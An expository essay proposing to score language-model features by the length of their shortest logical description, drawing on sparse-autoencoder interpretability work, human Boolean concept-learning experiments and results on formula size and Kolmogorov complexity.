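# Description length as a measure of how alien a language model's features are

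## Features, concepts and description length

The description length of a concept is the length of the shortest rule, in some fixed logical language, that separates the concept's members from everything else. Psychologists use it to measure how hard a concept is to learn. Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, found that people learn a concept less well when its shortest rule is longer. Large language models also sort text into categories. For example, one part of a model might become active on Arabic text and stay inactive on nearly everything else. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how these models work internally, have extracted many thousands of these categories and given them English labels. When a label fits badly, it is hard to know whether the labelling was careless, the category is complicated, or the model divides up text in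 a way that people do not. Description length might help tell these cases apart because it measures how much a person would have to say to define the category exactly.

### What a feature is

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers, layer after layer. Each number is the activity of one neuron. Looking for what the inputs that activate a neuron have in common often fails to show what the network has learned. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers suspect superposition, in which a network stores more patterns than it has neurons by giving each pattern its own combination of neurons. If the activity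 of 512 neurons is a point in a space of 512 dimensions, each combination is a direction in that space, and there is room for many more directions than neurons.

A feature is a direction or unit inside a network whose activity responds to some pattern in the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, at one point reserves the word for representations of concepts that humans can interpret, though it also allows for concepts that have no natural human description. Under the narrower usage no feature could be alien, so here a feature need not have a meaning that anyone can state.

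The usual tool for extracting features is the sparse autoencoder, an extra network that rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features drawn from a large learned dictionary. Bricken and colleagues applied it to a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using records of those neurons' activity at 8 billion points in text. For each record x, the first half of the autoencoder computes a strength for every feature in the dictionary (4,096 of them in the run they examined most closely) and sets any negative strength to zero. The second half tries to rebuild the record as a weighted sum:

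x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆(x)·d₄₀₉₆

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i, fᵢ(x) is its strength on this token, and b is a constant offset. Training adjusts both halves to keep the squared error of the rebuilt record and the sum of the strengths small. The penalty on the sum pushes most strengths to zero, which leaves each token with a handful of active features. Penalising the number of active features would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that this number has a slope of zero almost everywhere, so training would have no slope to follow.

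The autoencoder learns features without being told what they should mean, which makes it attractive for finding unfamiliar ones. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that using it means accepting a theory in which features are rarely active and lie along straight directions. Researchers disagree about how well it recovers the features a model actually uses. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that differences in design and evaluation complicate any conclusion about the method's effectiveness. Barez and colleagues warn that many extracted features may play no causal part in the model. A strange feature may therefore be an artifact of the autoencoder.

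### From a firing set to a concept

One of the 4,096 features responds to Arabic script, which makes up only 0.13% of the tokens in the model's training data but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active. Bricken and colleagues found that this share rose with the strength of the activation, from 25% where the feature was barely on to 98% where its strength exceeded 5.

The firing set of a feature is the set of inputs, in a given sample, on which the feature is active above a stated threshold. For the Arabic feature, about one token in five in the firing set is not Arabic when the threshold is zero, and one in fifty when the threshold is 5. The feature also tends to miss the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, where a neighbouring feature fires instead. When the model's tokenizer splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, the feature typically fires only on the last one. "Arabic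 script" is thus a good short description, but it excludes some tokens on which the feature fires and includes some on which it doesn't. A complete description would have to add these errors in some form, for instance as a list of exceptions after the rule, which is called a two-part code.

The autoencoder's design also affects the firing set. In one common variant that Barez and colleagues describe, each feature has its own learned cut-off. In another, only the k strongest features on a token count as active, so a token can be left out of a feature's firing set because other features were stronger on that token.

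Once a threshold is fixed, a feature divides a set of objects into members and non-members, as a concept does in a psychology experiment. *The Logical Primitives of Thought* (Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman, 2016) frames concept learning as a task in which someone receives a set of objects and must pick out some of them, such as the ones that are red or green. For a language model, the objects are tokens together with the text before them, and the members are those in the firing set. *Position* (2025), an essay on the uses of sparse autoencoders, instead identifies concepts through descriptions in ordinary English. Using that definition here would prejudge whether a given feature has a usable description.

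Treating a feature as a yes-or-no division discards how strongly the feature fires and how it affects the model's output. When Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature's contribution, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens, which is good evidence that the model uses the feature. The firing set doesn't include this effect, so two features that fire on the same tokens but push the output in opposite directions would count as one concept.

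A sample of N inputs has 2ᴺ possible firing sets, and each can be described by listing its members. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) make the same point about a network's internal states. A real network has finitely many states, so any property of them has a finite description, and the open question is how long that description has to be.

### Writing a concept down

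The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. A vocabulary is the set of basic properties that a description may mention, such as red or square. Operators, such as "and", "or" and "not", combine these properties. A grammar consists of a vocabulary, a set of operators, the rules for combining them and how much each adds to a description's length.

The term "grammar" comes from linguistics, and *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) shows how it applies to concepts. The paper's toy grammar starts with the symbol A, which one rule replaces with Aa and another replaces with b. Using the first rule twice and then the second turns A into Aa, then Aaa, then baa. If the letters are replaced with properties and operators, the same process produces formulas that are true of some objects and false of others. In the paper's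 model of a human learner, the probability of a formula before the learner has seen any examples falls roughly exponentially with the number of symbols in it, so the learner needs more evidence to believe a longer formula.

The simplest way to measure a formula's length is to count only its literals. A literal is one mention of a property, or of its negation, in a formula; "red and not square" has two. Feldman counts the literals in the shortest formula for a concept built from "and", "or" and "not", and calls the result Boolean complexity.

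Suppose the vocabulary has two properties, a for red and b for square, and the world holds four objects.

| Object | (a and b) or (a and not b) | (a and b) or (not a and not b) |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | member | member |
| Red circle | member | |
| Blue square | | |
| Blue circle | | member |

Both formulas in the table are in disjunctive normal form, an uncompressed description that lists each member in full, with "or" between members. With D properties and P members, the list has D × P literals, so each formula here has four.

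The left-hand formula simplifies to a. Both of its parts contain a, so it equals "a and (b or not b)", and the bracketed part is true of everything. This reduces the formula from four literals to one, which in English describes the red things.

The formula for the concept on the right cannot be shortened. Painting the blue square red brings it into the concept, while painting the blue circle red takes it out. If a formula mentions a only once, turning an object red can never remove it from the concept when the literal is a, and can never add it when the literal is "not a". The formula therefore needs both a and "not a". The same argument applies to b, so no formula in this grammar has fewer than four literals. The two concepts have the same number of members and start from lists of the same length, but only the one on the left can be compressed.

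Proofs this easy are rare because finding the shortest formula is computationally intractable in general. Feldman relied on approximate methods such as the factoring used above.

The result also depends on the grammar. If the operators include "if and only if", the right-hand concept becomes "a if and only if b", which has two literals. Piantadosi and colleagues conclude more generally that simplicity is not purely objective. The vocabulary matters as much as the operators. If "in Arabic script" is a basic property, the Arabic feature takes about one literal plus its exceptions, but if the vocabulary contains only individual characters, it takes dozens. There is no agreed vocabulary for text, though *Semantic Regexes* (Boggust, Ren and colleagues, 2025) proposes a structured language for describing features. Its basic terms match an exact string, a word in all its forms, or any word from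 a field of meaning such as colours, and users can combine them in sequence or restrict them to a context. In this language, a feature that fires on a politician's last name after a title can be described with two terms.

### Three meanings of "alien"

Pierucci and colleagues find that writers on AI use "alien" for systems with unusual abilities, systems with foreign goals, and scientific ideas that no existing research community was likely to arrive at. A single feature can be called alien because people have trouble learning from examples how it divides inputs, because stating that division in the terms people use takes a long rule, or because the concept is absent from human thought.

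These are different, though easy to confuse. A statutory definition of tax residence can run to pages of day counts, exceptions and exceptions to the exceptions. It is long by any reasonable measure, but people wrote it. In a vocabulary of height, hair and age, no rule for picking out the members of one's own family is much shorter than a list of them, yet children learn to recognize them without effort. A feature can also be easy to describe but unfamiliar to people. One that Bricken and colleagues found fires on the first token of an Arabic letter that the tokenizer has split in two. Readers of Arabic don't need this distinction, because the letters are whole on paper.

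People can learn some concepts that only a machine had before, as an example from chess shows. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, describe how researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero that were new to human players, then taught them to four top grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues call these concepts "alien, but learnable". Ayonrinde and Jaburi would not call them alien, because they reserve the term for concepts that matter to a machine's computation and that nobody can translate into human terms, even with effort and good explanations. No one knows whether such concepts exist, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats it as an open question whether people could, even in principle, understand the non-human concepts that networks learn.

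A concept that people lack will often look long because they have no word for it. Hewitt and colleagues concede that existing words can probably describe any concept, though the description would be long and cumbersome, and they ask the reader to imagine talking about houses without the word "house". Once somebody coins a term for the concept, its description shrinks to one literal. Length is therefore a clue to absence, but the tax code and the split letters show that people can have concepts with long descriptions and lack concepts with short ones.

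### The proposal

The proposal is to measure how foreign a feature is to human ways of dividing things up by the length of the shortest rule for its firing set, in a grammar fitted to how people learn concepts. A second measurement, in a grammar fitted to the network, would help to separate features that are complicated in any terms from features that are complicated only in human terms. Psychologists have measured how description length affects the learning of small artificial concepts, and interpretability researchers have dictionaries of features with known firing sets. No published study appears to have combined the two by scoring a language model's features in a grammar fitted to human learners.

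Much of the case for interpretability as a safety measure assumes that people can understand a model's concepts once they have found them. If a feature's shortest human rule takes two hundred literals, a ten-word label leaves out most of the rule, and the missing part may cover the inputs on which the model misbehaves. If the model relies on many such features, there is a limit to what auditors can learn by reading them, even with better labels. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that it is unclear how mechanistic interpretability could proceed at all if most of a model's concepts were beyond human understanding.

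Researchers who look inside language models keep finding familiar things, such as sentiment, refusal and place names. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that these findings reveal much about the models. Most of the methods start from a category that a human has already named, and even methods that do not, such as sparse autoencoders, are usually credited for features that someone can label. A length score would at least apply to features that nobody has managed to label.

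## Experiments on people: are concepts with longer rules harder to learn?

The evidence that longer rules are harder to learn comes from experiments with small sets of simple objects. In the best known, from 1961, the psychologists Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins gave people objects that varied in three properties, such as shape, colour and size, with two possible values for each. This makes eight objects, and 70 ways to pick four of them as the members of a concept. Many of these concepts have the same logical form. For example, "the squares" and "the large things" differ only in which property matters. Grouping the 70 concepts by form gives six types.

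In the table below, a stands for red, b for square and c for large. The other values are blue, circle and small.

| Type | Members | Formula | Literals |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | blue things | not a | 1 |
| II | red squares and blue circles | (a and b) or (not a and not b) | 4 |
| III | blue things except the large square, plus the large red circle | (not a and not (b and c)) or (a and not b and c) | 6 |
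| IV | blue things except the large square, plus the small red circle | (not a and not (b and c)) or (a and not b and not c) | 6 |
| V | blue things except the large square, plus the large red square | (not a and not (b and c)) or (a and b and c) | 6 |
| VI | things with none or exactly two of the properties red, square and large | (not a and ((b and c) or (not b and not c))) or (a and ((b and not c) or (not b and c))) | 10 |

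Types III, IV and V share three members and differ only in which red object is the fourth. Type IV can also be described as the objects with at most one of the properties red, square and large. Its most typical member is the small blue circle, and each of the other three differs from it in one property, an arrangement psychologists call family resemblance. Type VI is a parity function, which means membership depends on whether an object has an odd or even number of these properties.

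In one version of the experiment, people saw the objects one at a time, guessed whether each belonged to the concept and then found out whether they were right. The researchers counted errors until a learner had sorted all eight objects correctly four times in a row (Kurtz, 2005, *Abstraction versus Selective Attention in Classification Learning*). Goodwin and Johnson-Laird's review of this research, *The acquisition of Boolean concepts*, describes other versions in which people saw all the objects at once, already sorted, and had to remember the concept and state a rule for it. The results were much the same in all versions. Type I was the easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and type VI was the hardest.

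Neisser and Weene suggested in 1962 that a concept's difficulty depends on the length of its shortest description. According to Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, their account did not explain the order of the six types, and psychologists largely moved on to other questions.

### Feldman's test of 41 concept types

Feldman returned to the idea in 2000, pointing out that the shortest formulas he could find for the six types had 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 literals. These lengths match the order of difficulty for people, including the tie in the middle. To see whether the match held more widely, he tested all 41 types of concept with three or four properties in which the smaller group contains two, three or four objects. These types fall into six families.

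| Properties | Objects in smaller group | Concept types | Study time (seconds) | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | 20 | 27 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 44 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 15 | 45 |
| 4 | 4 | 19 | 20 | 57 |

The objects were drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. For each concept, a computer showed all the amoebas on one screen, with the members at the top and the rest below. Participants studied the screen for five seconds per amoeba in the smaller of the two groups. They then saw every amoeba again, one at a time in random order, and pressed a button to say whether it was a member. Each person worked on only one family, and the computer reassigned the properties at random for each new concept, so that shading, for example, did not always play the same role.

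Participants saw most of the types in both polarities, with the concept's label on the smaller group of objects in one and on the larger group in the other. The six Shepard types have no polarity because their groups are equal in size, which left 76 conditions to compare.

People became less accurate as the formulas grew longer, and they did better when the smaller group carried the label. Length and polarity together account for half of the variation in accuracy between conditions (R² = 0.50). Within single families, ignoring polarity, R² for length ranged from 0.37 to 0.98. The top of that range is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the families have only three types each, and three points often fall close to a line by chance. Feldman acknowledges that much of the variation remains unexplained, especially among concepts with four properties and those in which the larger group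 carries the label.

Length cannot explain the effect of polarity. Putting "not" in front of a formula turns a concept into its opposite without adding any literals, so a concept and its opposite always have the same length. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird attribute almost 20% of the variation to polarity, which leaves about 30% for length. They also mention that the new data did not exactly reproduce Shepard's order for the six types.

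Polarity did help explain an older result. Researchers in the 1960s knew that people learn "red and square" more easily than "red or square", although each has two literals, and many concluded that logical complexity did not explain why some concepts are harder to learn. Feldman observed that both concepts divide the four possible objects into a group of one and a group of three. The smaller group contains the members of "red and square" but the non-members of "red or square". On this reading, the two concepts are equally complex, but people prefer the members to be the smaller group.

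### Shorter formulas

The lengths in this experiment were approximate, and some were wrong. *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Vigo, 2006) found shorter formulas for some of the six types, using a procedure based on the Quine–McCluskey method, a standard technique for simplifying Boolean formulas. The corrected lengths no longer matched the order of difficulty for people.

Type III shows how this happened. Listed in full, its four members are:

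(not a and not b and not c) or (not a and not b and c) or (not a and b and not c) or (a and not b and c)

The six-literal formula comes from sorting these by colour. Three are blue, which gives "not a and not (b and c)", and the red one needs a clause of its own, "a and not b and c". Sorting them by size works better. The small members are a blue circle and a blue square, so shape drops out and leaves "not a and not c". The large members are a blue circle and a red circle, so colour drops out and leaves "not b and c". Together these make

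(not a and not c) or (not b and c)

or, in English, small blue things and large circles. This has four literals, and no formula built from "and", "or" and "not" can have fewer. Enlarging an object can add it to the concept or remove it, so both c and "not c" must appear, and colour and shape matter too.

Type III therefore ties with type II, although people in the standard experiments find type II easier. In the corrected list that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird print, type IV also shrinks, to five literals, as in "not (a and (b or c)) and not (b and c)", while types V and VI stay at six and ten. Types III, IV and V now differ in length, although people find them about equally hard.

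In 2007 Lafond, Lacouture and Mineau applied a new procedure of their own to a catalogue of 253 concept types and revised the complexity of 148. In their new experiments, participants used similar rules that were longer than necessary. One explanation is a model called RULEX, in which people try simple rules first and, when one nearly works, keep it and store the exceptions.

This may be why the uncorrected lengths fitted people so well. A learner who guesses "blue" gets six of the eight objects right in types III, IV and V. That leaves two exceptions to memorize in each type, so the three should be equally hard. The six-literal formulas have the same structure, a rule about blue things with one object removed and one added. Feldman's factoring seems to have stopped at the same sort of rule as people do. If so, a score meant to track human difficulty should perhaps use the length of the rule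 a person is likely to find rather than the true minimum.

In an experiment by Goodwin and Johnson-Laird, participants worked out how the positions of three switches controlled a light and then described the rule. Only 2% of the descriptions were minimal formulas in "and", "or" and "not", and the correct minimal lengths did not predict how hard the problems were. Many people described the rules in other ways, for instance by saying that two switches were "in the same position". Every theory predicted that one particular concept would be difficult, but people found it easy because they noticed that the light came on when the switches were all on or all off.

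The evidence supports the broader trend better than it supports the order of the six types. Vigo (2009), in *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*, counts 9 wrong lengths among the original 41. Across those 41 types, leaving out the versions in which the larger group has the label, the original lengths give an R² of 0.45 and the corrected ones 0.42. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird call the predictions of the corrected lengths "much less successful", which is fair for the six types but hard to reconcile with so small a drop across the 41. On average, people learn concepts with longer formulas less well, but the evidence no longer supports Feldman's stronger claim that difficulty is directly proportional to the length of the shortest formula.

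### Explanations without formulas

A correlation between rule length and difficulty doesn't show that people represent concepts as formulas. According to exemplar theories, people remember the individual examples they have seen and judge a new object by its similarity to them. In one common version, the chance that someone calls an object a member of the concept is its total similarity to the remembered members divided by its total similarity to all the remembered examples. Similarity falls by some factor for each property on which two objects differ.

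Suppose that factor is a quarter. A large red square in type II has a similarity of 1 to itself, 1/4 to the small red square, 1/16 to the large blue circle and 1/64 to the small blue circle, for a total of 1.33. Its similarities to all eight objects add up to 1.95, so the model classifies it as a member with probability 0.68. Every object in type II has the same chance of a correct answer. The same calculation gives an average of 0.75 for type IV, because its members resemble one another more. The model therefore predicts that type II is harder than type IV, the reverse of what Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins found.

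Attention can fix this, because size is irrelevant in type II and a learner who ignores it can attend more closely to colour and shape. If a mismatch in either of those then cuts similarity to an eighth, the chance of a correct answer rises to 0.80. In type IV all three properties matter equally, so ignoring one doesn't help. ALCOVE, a neural network built on these principles, learns from its errors how much weight to give each property and reproduces the order of difficulty of the six types.

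ALCOVE does less well on a wider range of concepts. Vigo cites an R² of 0.21 for it across all 76 conditions, and notes that it cannot produce the effect of polarity. Aitkin and Feldman (2006), in *Subjective Complexity of Categories Defined over Three-Valued Features*, object more generally that exemplar theories do not extract regularities, so any effect of complexity is a by-product of comparing examples and depends heavily on how a researcher sets the parameters.

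Prototype theories replace the stored examples with a single typical or average member. This works for type IV, which has an obvious typical member, but not for type II. The red squares and blue circles have the same average as the red circles and blue squares, so comparing an object with one prototype cannot tell members from non-members. The SUSTAIN model avoids this problem by allowing a concept to have several clusters, each similar to a prototype.

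Vigo takes a different approach, which is to ask how much of a concept stays the same when one property changes. Take the four blue things of type I and reverse their colour. All of them become red, so none is still a member. Reverse their shape and the same four blue things are there as before, and likewise for size. The three proportions are 0, 1 and 1. For type III, reversing any property leaves half of the resulting objects inside the concept, so the proportions are ½, ½ and ½. Vigo treats these numbers as the sides of a box, takes the length of its diagonal as the degree of invariance, and defines

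structural complexity = number of members ÷ (invariance + 1)

For type I, the diagonal is √2, or 1.41, and the complexity is 4 ÷ 2.41 = 1.66. For type III, the diagonal is 0.87 and the complexity is 2.14.

Goodwin and Johnson-Laird favour a theory of mental models, in which people imagine the possible members of a concept and then drop whatever is irrelevant. If a disease involves fever and a rash, with or without a headache, the headache is irrelevant, so the two possibilities reduce to one, fever with a rash. On this theory, a concept is harder to learn when more possibilities remain at the end. The table lists these measures alongside the two sets of lengths.

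| Type | Literals, original | Literals, corrected | Structural complexity | Mental models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 1 | 1.66 | 1 |
| II | 4 | 4 | 2.00 | 2 |
| III | 6 | 4 | 2.14 | 2 |
| IV | 6 | 5 | 2.14 | 3 |
| V | 6 | 6 | 2.34 | 3 |
| VI | 10 | 10 | 4.00 | 4 |

Only the original lengths match the standard human order exactly, but they are not the true minimum lengths. Structural complexity nearly matches it, but predicts that type V is slightly harder than III and IV. Mental models and the corrected lengths both predict that types II and III are equally hard. Across the 41 types, structural complexity has an R² of 0.64, against 0.42 for corrected length. With all 76 conditions, its R² falls to 0.42, while Goodwin and Johnson-Laird report 0.57 for mental models. The original lengths reach 0.50 on the same data, but only with polarity added as a second predictor. Other competing accounts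 include Bayesian models that learn rules from a grammar, such as that of Goodman and colleagues.

These differences are too small to settle which theory is right, and some of the rival theories are similar to description length. The number of mental models is roughly the number of clauses joined by "or" after irrelevant properties are removed, so it measures length in clauses instead of literals. Invariance is high when some properties don't affect whether an object belongs to the concept, and such concepts also have short formulas. Exemplar theories are the real alternative, since they can explain why some concepts are harder than others without any description.

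### The order depends on the task

The shortest formula for a concept is the same whatever the objects look like, so if difficulty depended on length alone, changing the objects would not change the order of difficulty. Nosofsky and Palmeri (1996), in *Learning to classify integral-dimension stimuli*, tested this by teaching the six types to 288 students, 48 for each type, using colour patches that varied in hue, brightness and saturation. People find these three properties hard to attend to separately. The new order, from easiest to hardest, was I, IV, III, V, II, VI.

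Type II had gone from second easiest to second hardest, though it produced only slightly more errors than type V and the difference could be chance. An exemplar theorist would expect the change, because learners who cannot ignore the irrelevant property lose the advantage that attention gave them in type II. When Nosofsky and Palmeri fitted ALCOVE to the data, the model matched them best when it did not learn to shift attention. It then accounted for 94% of the variation in errors over the course of learning. This is strong evidence that description length predicts difficulty only when people can pick out the properties in the vocabulary one by one.

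Other learners also find type II hard. Pape, Kurtz and Sayama (2014), in *Complexity Measures and Concept Learning*, cite a study in which four rhesus monkeys learned type II more slowly than types III to V, and another in which type II was the hardest of the four types tested for children aged three, five and eight. Pape and colleagues call I, IV, III, V, II, VI the "general" order and regard the familiar order as a special case that arises when human adults classify objects with easily separable properties.

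Even human adults don't always find type II easier. Kurtz used patterned squares with less obvious differences, such as a smooth or dotted texture and the presence of a diagonal line. Learners of type II were correct 71% of the time during training, and learners of type IV 72%. More type II learners reached perfect performance, 44% against 26%, but the difference could have been due to chance. According to Pape and colleagues, a later review and series of experiments by Kurtz and colleagues found that type II has an advantage over types III to V only when the instructions encourage people to look for rules or attend to particular properties.

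If that is right, the tie between types II and III is no longer evidence against the corrected lengths, since people also find those two equally hard. Types IV and V would be evidence against them instead, because their formulas are longer than type II's but people learn them just as easily. The labels for the two groups also affect how difficult a concept is. Pertsova (2012), in *Linguistic categorization and complexity*, models the effect of giving each group its own name, instead of calling them members and non-members as other experiments do.

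Pape and colleagues propose a measure that covers both orders. It adds up, in bits, the uncertainty a learner would still have about membership after seeing none of an object's properties, then one, then two. In type II, seeing any one property leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as seeing none. Colour and shape together determine membership, but either of them paired with size still leaves 1 bit. In type IV, any single property leaves 0.81 bits and any pair leaves 0.5.

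A learner who always looks at the most informative properties faces a total of 1 + 1 + 0 = 2 bits in type II and 1 + 0.81 + 0.5 = 2.31 bits in type IV, so type II is easier. A learner who cannot choose faces the average over all pairs, which raises the total for type II to 2.67 bits but leaves type IV at 2.31, so type IV is easier. Across all six types, the first calculation gives the standard order and the second gives the general order. A researcher therefore has to decide beforehand which kind of learner is taking part. For a language model's features, this means knowing whether human readers can separate the properties of text that the vocabulary names, which experiments with shapes and colours cannot show.

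### From amoebas to everyday concepts

Most properties outside the laboratory have more than two values. Aitkin and Feldman acknowledge that counting literals doesn't extend easily to such cases, so they use a related measure called algebraic complexity. It breaks a concept into regularities of the form "if an object is red, then it is not a square" and counts the literals needed to state them all. They tested it on 14 students with three colours and three shapes. Accuracy fell as complexity rose, but the R² was only 0.06 for concepts that split the nine objects into groups of three and six, and 0.11 for those that split them into groups of four and five. Those regressions used 112 and 140 separate scores, which are noisier than the 76 averages behind Feldman's 0.50, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Even so, this is weak support for extending the law to text, where a property such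 as "which word comes next" has tens of thousands of values.

The small number of properties may also favour rules. Kurtz points out that with three properties, six of the eight objects in a family resemblance concept are borderline cases, which resemble their own group's typical member only slightly more than the other group's. Everyday categories have many more properties and clearer members, so Kurtz raised the number of properties to five. People learning the type II rule were still more likely to master it, but they made more errors while learning than people learning the family resemblance concept. When Kurtz also removed the borderline cases from training, the family resemblance concept became easier to learn than the rule, even though it depended on five properties and the rule on only two.

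Kloos and Sloutsky (2008) describe an experiment in which babies three to four months old saw six rounds of pictures of, for example, cats, and could then tell new cats from dogs. Nobody can write a short formula for "cat" using shapes and colours, yet babies learn something of the category easily, while adults struggle with concepts that a dozen literals define exactly. The comparison is loose, because telling cats from dogs is much easier than classifying every possible object without error. But it suggests that needing a long formula in a poor vocabulary is weak evidence that people will find a concept hard.

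Some concepts do have definitions of the kind these experiments use. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird give as examples the diagnostic criteria for mental disorders and the baseball rule that a "ball" is a pitch that misses the strike zone and that the batter doesn't swing at. Other concepts depend on relations, such as "cousin". A cousin is the child of an uncle or aunt, and no list of a person's own properties can express that.

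The amoeba experiments also cover a narrow range of lengths. A concept with four members and four properties takes at most sixteen literals, even when the formula simply lists the members. A feature of a language model could need hundreds. Well before that length, people may stop looking for a rule and memorize the cases, as Kurtz thinks they must already do in type VI. After that, a longer formula might not make a concept any harder to learn, but no experiment described here was large enough to test this.

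## Theory: how the choice of grammar changes which concepts count as simple

Feldman and his critics disputed lengths in a single grammar, whose operators are "and", "or" and "not". A grammar with other operators can rank the same concepts differently by length. XOR is true when exactly one of two things is true, and negating it gives "if and only if". Since only literals count, "not" adds no length, so a grammar with XOR as a primitive can express "if and only if" just as briefly. The table shows how adding XOR affects the six Shepard types, with a for red, b for square and c for large as before.

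| Type | Shortest formula when XOR is available | Literals with XOR | Literals without |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | not a | 1 | 1 |
| II | a if and only if b | 2 | 4 |
| V | a if and only if (b and c) | 3 | 6 |
| VI | a if and only if (b XOR c) | 3 | 10 |
| III | (not a and not c) or (not b and c) | 4 | 4 |
| IV | not (a and (b or c)) and not (b and c) | 5 | 5 |

People find type VI the hardest whether or not they can attend to the properties separately, but a grammar that includes XOR makes type VI simpler than types III and IV.

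Allowing XOR does not shorten the formula for type III, which still needs four literals. A three-literal formula would mention each property once, so it would combine two of them and then combine the result with the third. Fixing the third property would then leave the first result, its opposite, or a constant. Suppose the third property is size. Among small objects the members are the blue ones, and among large objects they are the circles. "Blue" and "circle" are neither the same nor opposites, so size cannot be the third property. Colour and shape fail the same test. A longer argument of this kind shows that type IV still needs five literals.

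Carcassi and Szymanik (2022), in *Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, print a similar reversal for simpler concepts. They list the shortest formulas for all 16 concepts that two properties can define, in three grammars. Counting every symbol in their formulas, operators as well as properties, gives these lengths:

| Concept | Grammar with only "not both" | Grammar with "not", "and", "or", "neither" | Grammar with "not", "or", XOR |
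|---|---|---|---|
| red and square | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| red or square | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| red XOR square | 11 | 7 | 3 |

In the last grammar, the shortest formula for "red and square" is "not (not red or not square)", which is longer than the shortest formula for any of the other 15 concepts. The formula has two literals, as in the middle grammar, so this reversal appears only if operators count toward length.

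### Parity with eight properties

A gap of a few literals grows with the number of properties. For example, the parity function of eight properties is true of objects that have an odd number of them, which is 128 of the 256 possible objects.

In disjunctive normal form, which allows only a list of clauses joined by "or", every clause for parity has to mention all eight properties. A clause that left out size would admit both a large object and an otherwise identical small one, and only one of them is a member. Each clause therefore covers a single object, and the formula needs 128 clauses of eight literals, or 1,024 literals in all. Jukna's *Boolean Function Complexity* gives this argument for any number of properties. No concept needs more clauses than parity, according to Wolfram Science's *[Boolean] formula sizes*, so in this grammar parity is as complex as a concept can be.

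If "and" and "or" can be nested freely, 64 literals are enough for the parity of eight properties. The parity of two properties is "(p and not q) or (not p and q)", which mentions each of them twice. For four properties, p and q are each the parity of two properties, with four literals each, and each appears twice, which makes 16. Doubling the number of properties again, to eight, makes 64. The University of Waterloo course notes *Boolean Formulas* build the formula this way and show that it has n² literals for n properties when n is a power of two. For other n, *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2023) proves that the same construction needs at most 4n².

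Nobody can improve on 64. In 1971 Khrapchenko found a lower limit on the length of any formula built from "and", "or" and "not". It depends on the pairs of objects that differ in exactly one property, where one object is a member and the other isn't. *The quantum adversary method and classical formula size lower bounds* states the result as

literals ≥ (number of such pairs)² ÷ (members × non-members)

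Changing any one property of a member of the parity concept turns it into a non-member, so there are 128 × 8 = 1,024 pairs, and the limit is 1,024² ÷ (128 × 128) = 64. For type II the limit is 4, which is also exact. But the limit is often much too low. Type III has only six pairs, which gives a limit of 2.25, though its shortest formula has four literals. Counting the pairs gives much the same information as Vigo's invariance, which is lower when changing one property often takes an object out of the concept.

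With XOR as a primitive, parity needs each property once.

| Properties | Disjunctive normal form | "And", "or", "not" | With XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 32 | 16 | 4 |
| 8 | 1,024 | 64 | 8 |
| 16 | 524,288 | 256 | 16 |

So the most complex concept in one grammar is, in another, as short as any concept that depends on all eight properties.

One of the last two columns grows as the square of the other, which fits a general pattern. A set of operators is complete if it can express every concept. *Boolean Basis, Formula Size, and Number of Modal Operators* recounts Pratt's 1975 proof that translating a formula from one complete set of two-input operators to another lengthens it at most polynomially. The first column grows exponentially because its grammar bans nesting.

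Relaxing the ban a little doesn't solve the problem. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that formulas with a fixed number of layers of "and" and "or" cannot express parity in polynomial length. With three layers, the proof's explicit lower limit on length applies only when there are at least 14,400 properties, so it doesn't help with concepts of the size that psychologists use.

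### Is the difference only a constant?

In a footnote, Piantadosi and colleagues mention a well-known reply to this problem. They write that Kolmogorov complexity comes close to solving it because it is arbitrary "only up to an additive constant". The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of ones and zeros is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A concept can be written as such a string, with a one for each member and a zero for each non-member.

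The programs have to run on some computer, and the result depends on which one. The computer must be universal, which means it can imitate any other computer when given the right instructions first. Let K_U(s) be the complexity of the string s on computer U, and let K_U(V) be the length of the shortest instructions that make U imitate V. The invariance theorem, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin found independently in the 1960s, is

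K_U(s) ≤ K_U(V) + K_V(s)

The proof combines instructions for imitating V with V's shortest program for s, which gives a program for s on U. The length of the instructions doesn't depend on s, so they add the same constant length for every string. Swapping U and V gives a limit in the other direction.

The theorem relies on being able to write the instructions once and reuse them. Suppose the grammar with "and", "or" and "not" also allowed definitions. Defining XOR would take four literals, and the parity of eight properties would then take eight more, for a total of 12. For 16 properties the total would be 20. A grammar with XOR as a primitive would always need just four fewer literals, however many properties there were. But the formulas in Boolean complexity have no definitions, so every use of XOR has to be written out in full. The difference is then 56 literals for eight properties and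 240 for 16, and it keeps growing with the number of properties.

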